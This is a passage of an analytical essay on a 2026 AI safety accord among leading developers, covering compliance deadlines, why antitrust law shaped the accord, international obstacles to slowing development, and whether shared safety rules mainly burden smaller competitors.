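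The companies set their first deadlines on 3 December. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the January date. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. The deadlines make it easier to see which companies have fallen behind. Until the deadlines pass, Anthropic's and OpenAI's evaluators are better evidence of safety investment than a signature.

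Companies can also meet the accord with controls of very different quality, because each designs its own controls and chooses its own auditor. thezvi makes a similar objection to the risk reports that Amodei wants the law to require, arguing that a company that tries to follow their spirit will produce a revealing report, but one that doesn't could easily satisfy the letter of the law.

### Antitrust law and the limit on pace

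American competition law helps explain why the accord covers audits but not the speed of development. A court may condemn an agreement among competitors to restrict output without weighing its benefits, and a pact to slow development could count as one.

The wording and form of an agreement therefore matter a great deal. Holland & Knight distinguishes a joint promise to slow development from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The accord resembles the second kind, since it makes every company responsible for its own technology. A federal law that protects joint research only partially protects pacing agreements, so the firm advises companies to involve the government and seek an explicit exemption.

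Amodei takes the same position in his essay. In a footnote, he suggests government mediation or antitrust waivers for the second step. Altman's remark that companies need not wait for an exemption is consistent with this, because the measures he had in mind, such as safety cases and outside auditors, do not require agreement among rivals.

Antitrust law is therefore a good explanation for why developers did not agree to limit their pace, but it is a poor excuse for a company that does little on its own. It also makes the lack of an agreement that autumn harder to interpret, because the developers might not have wanted one or their lawyers might not have let them discuss it.

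Politics was another obstacle. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto, and Chinese leaders dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* lists the four kinds of global agreement that Amodei had in mind, from easiest to hardest: a ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, shared testing before release, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a full slowdown or pause.

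The third would be hard to verify. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares it with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space but allowed them underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. Missiles were easy to count from satellites, but from outside, a data centre training a model's successor looks like one answering users' questions. The article also applies the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a clear leader may pause while the laggard races, and the laggard joins the pause once it fears a catastrophe enough. Amodei's essay relies more on restricting China's supply of chips, which would widen the US lead without making China more afraid of a catastrophe.

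### Do shared standards mainly burden smaller competitors?

Another possible explanation for all these events is that the leading companies support safety rules because the rules hurt their competitors more than themselves. The New Indian Express traces the idea to the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial races can make AI more dangerous, but stresses that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful laboratories in one country would agree on limits for everybody "behind an antitrust waiver".

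The argument rests on fixed costs. If a rule required every developer to spend $50 million a year on audits, a company with $40 billion in revenue would hardly notice, but ten small rivals with revenues of $100 million each would lose half their income and might close. If the large company picked up a fifth of their combined $1 billion in sales and kept half of that as profit, it would gain $100 million while spending $50 million, so it would want the rule even if the audits never prevented any harm.

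A limit on speed, by contrast, would bind the most advanced developers first, and a small company far from the frontier might never reach it. But if every leading company slows by the same amount, the one in front keeps its lead, whereas Anthropic loses six weeks of its lead when it delays alone by six weeks. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company that cares only about its lead and one that cares only about safety would both prefer the common limit.

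The companies reply that they made sacrifices for caution before anyone required them to. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead, and has argued for regulation even when people accused it of trying to capture its regulators. Some of his proposals are not ones that a company trying to protect itself would obviously want. He opposes letting a federal law override stricter state laws, and he says that obeying a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits. OpenAI says it wants a competitive industry rather than a race with a single winner.

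This reply is partly convincing. A company that wanted rules only to burden its rivals would have little reason to let METR in or delay its own training first. But early restraint can also pay for itself by attracting recruits and customers and improving the company's reputation with investors, and a company that already has evaluators would spend little to comply with a rule requiring them. Even support for state laws could be self-interested, because a small company would struggle more than a large one to follow many different sets of rules.

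Companies' positions on the details of future laws would be better evidence. A company worried mainly about safety should accept rules that start at a high level of capability or that cost small developers less. One that wants to shut out competitors should resist such exemptions or try to lower the threshold. It would also be informative if Anthropic followed its own policy of delaying a highly capable model while it has a clear lead, since it would bear the burden of the delay alone.

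If smaller developers had traded shares, share prices could also help show whether a common rule would mainly relieve the pressure to race or mainly drive out small companies. If it mainly relieves the pressure, news that makes the rule more likely should raise the value of the whole industry. If it mainly drives out small companies, the leaders' shares should rise and the small companies' should fall. Anthropic's share price rose by roughly 7 to 10 percent on the day of Amodei's second essay, but that is consistent with both effects, and Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day regardless of what he wrote.
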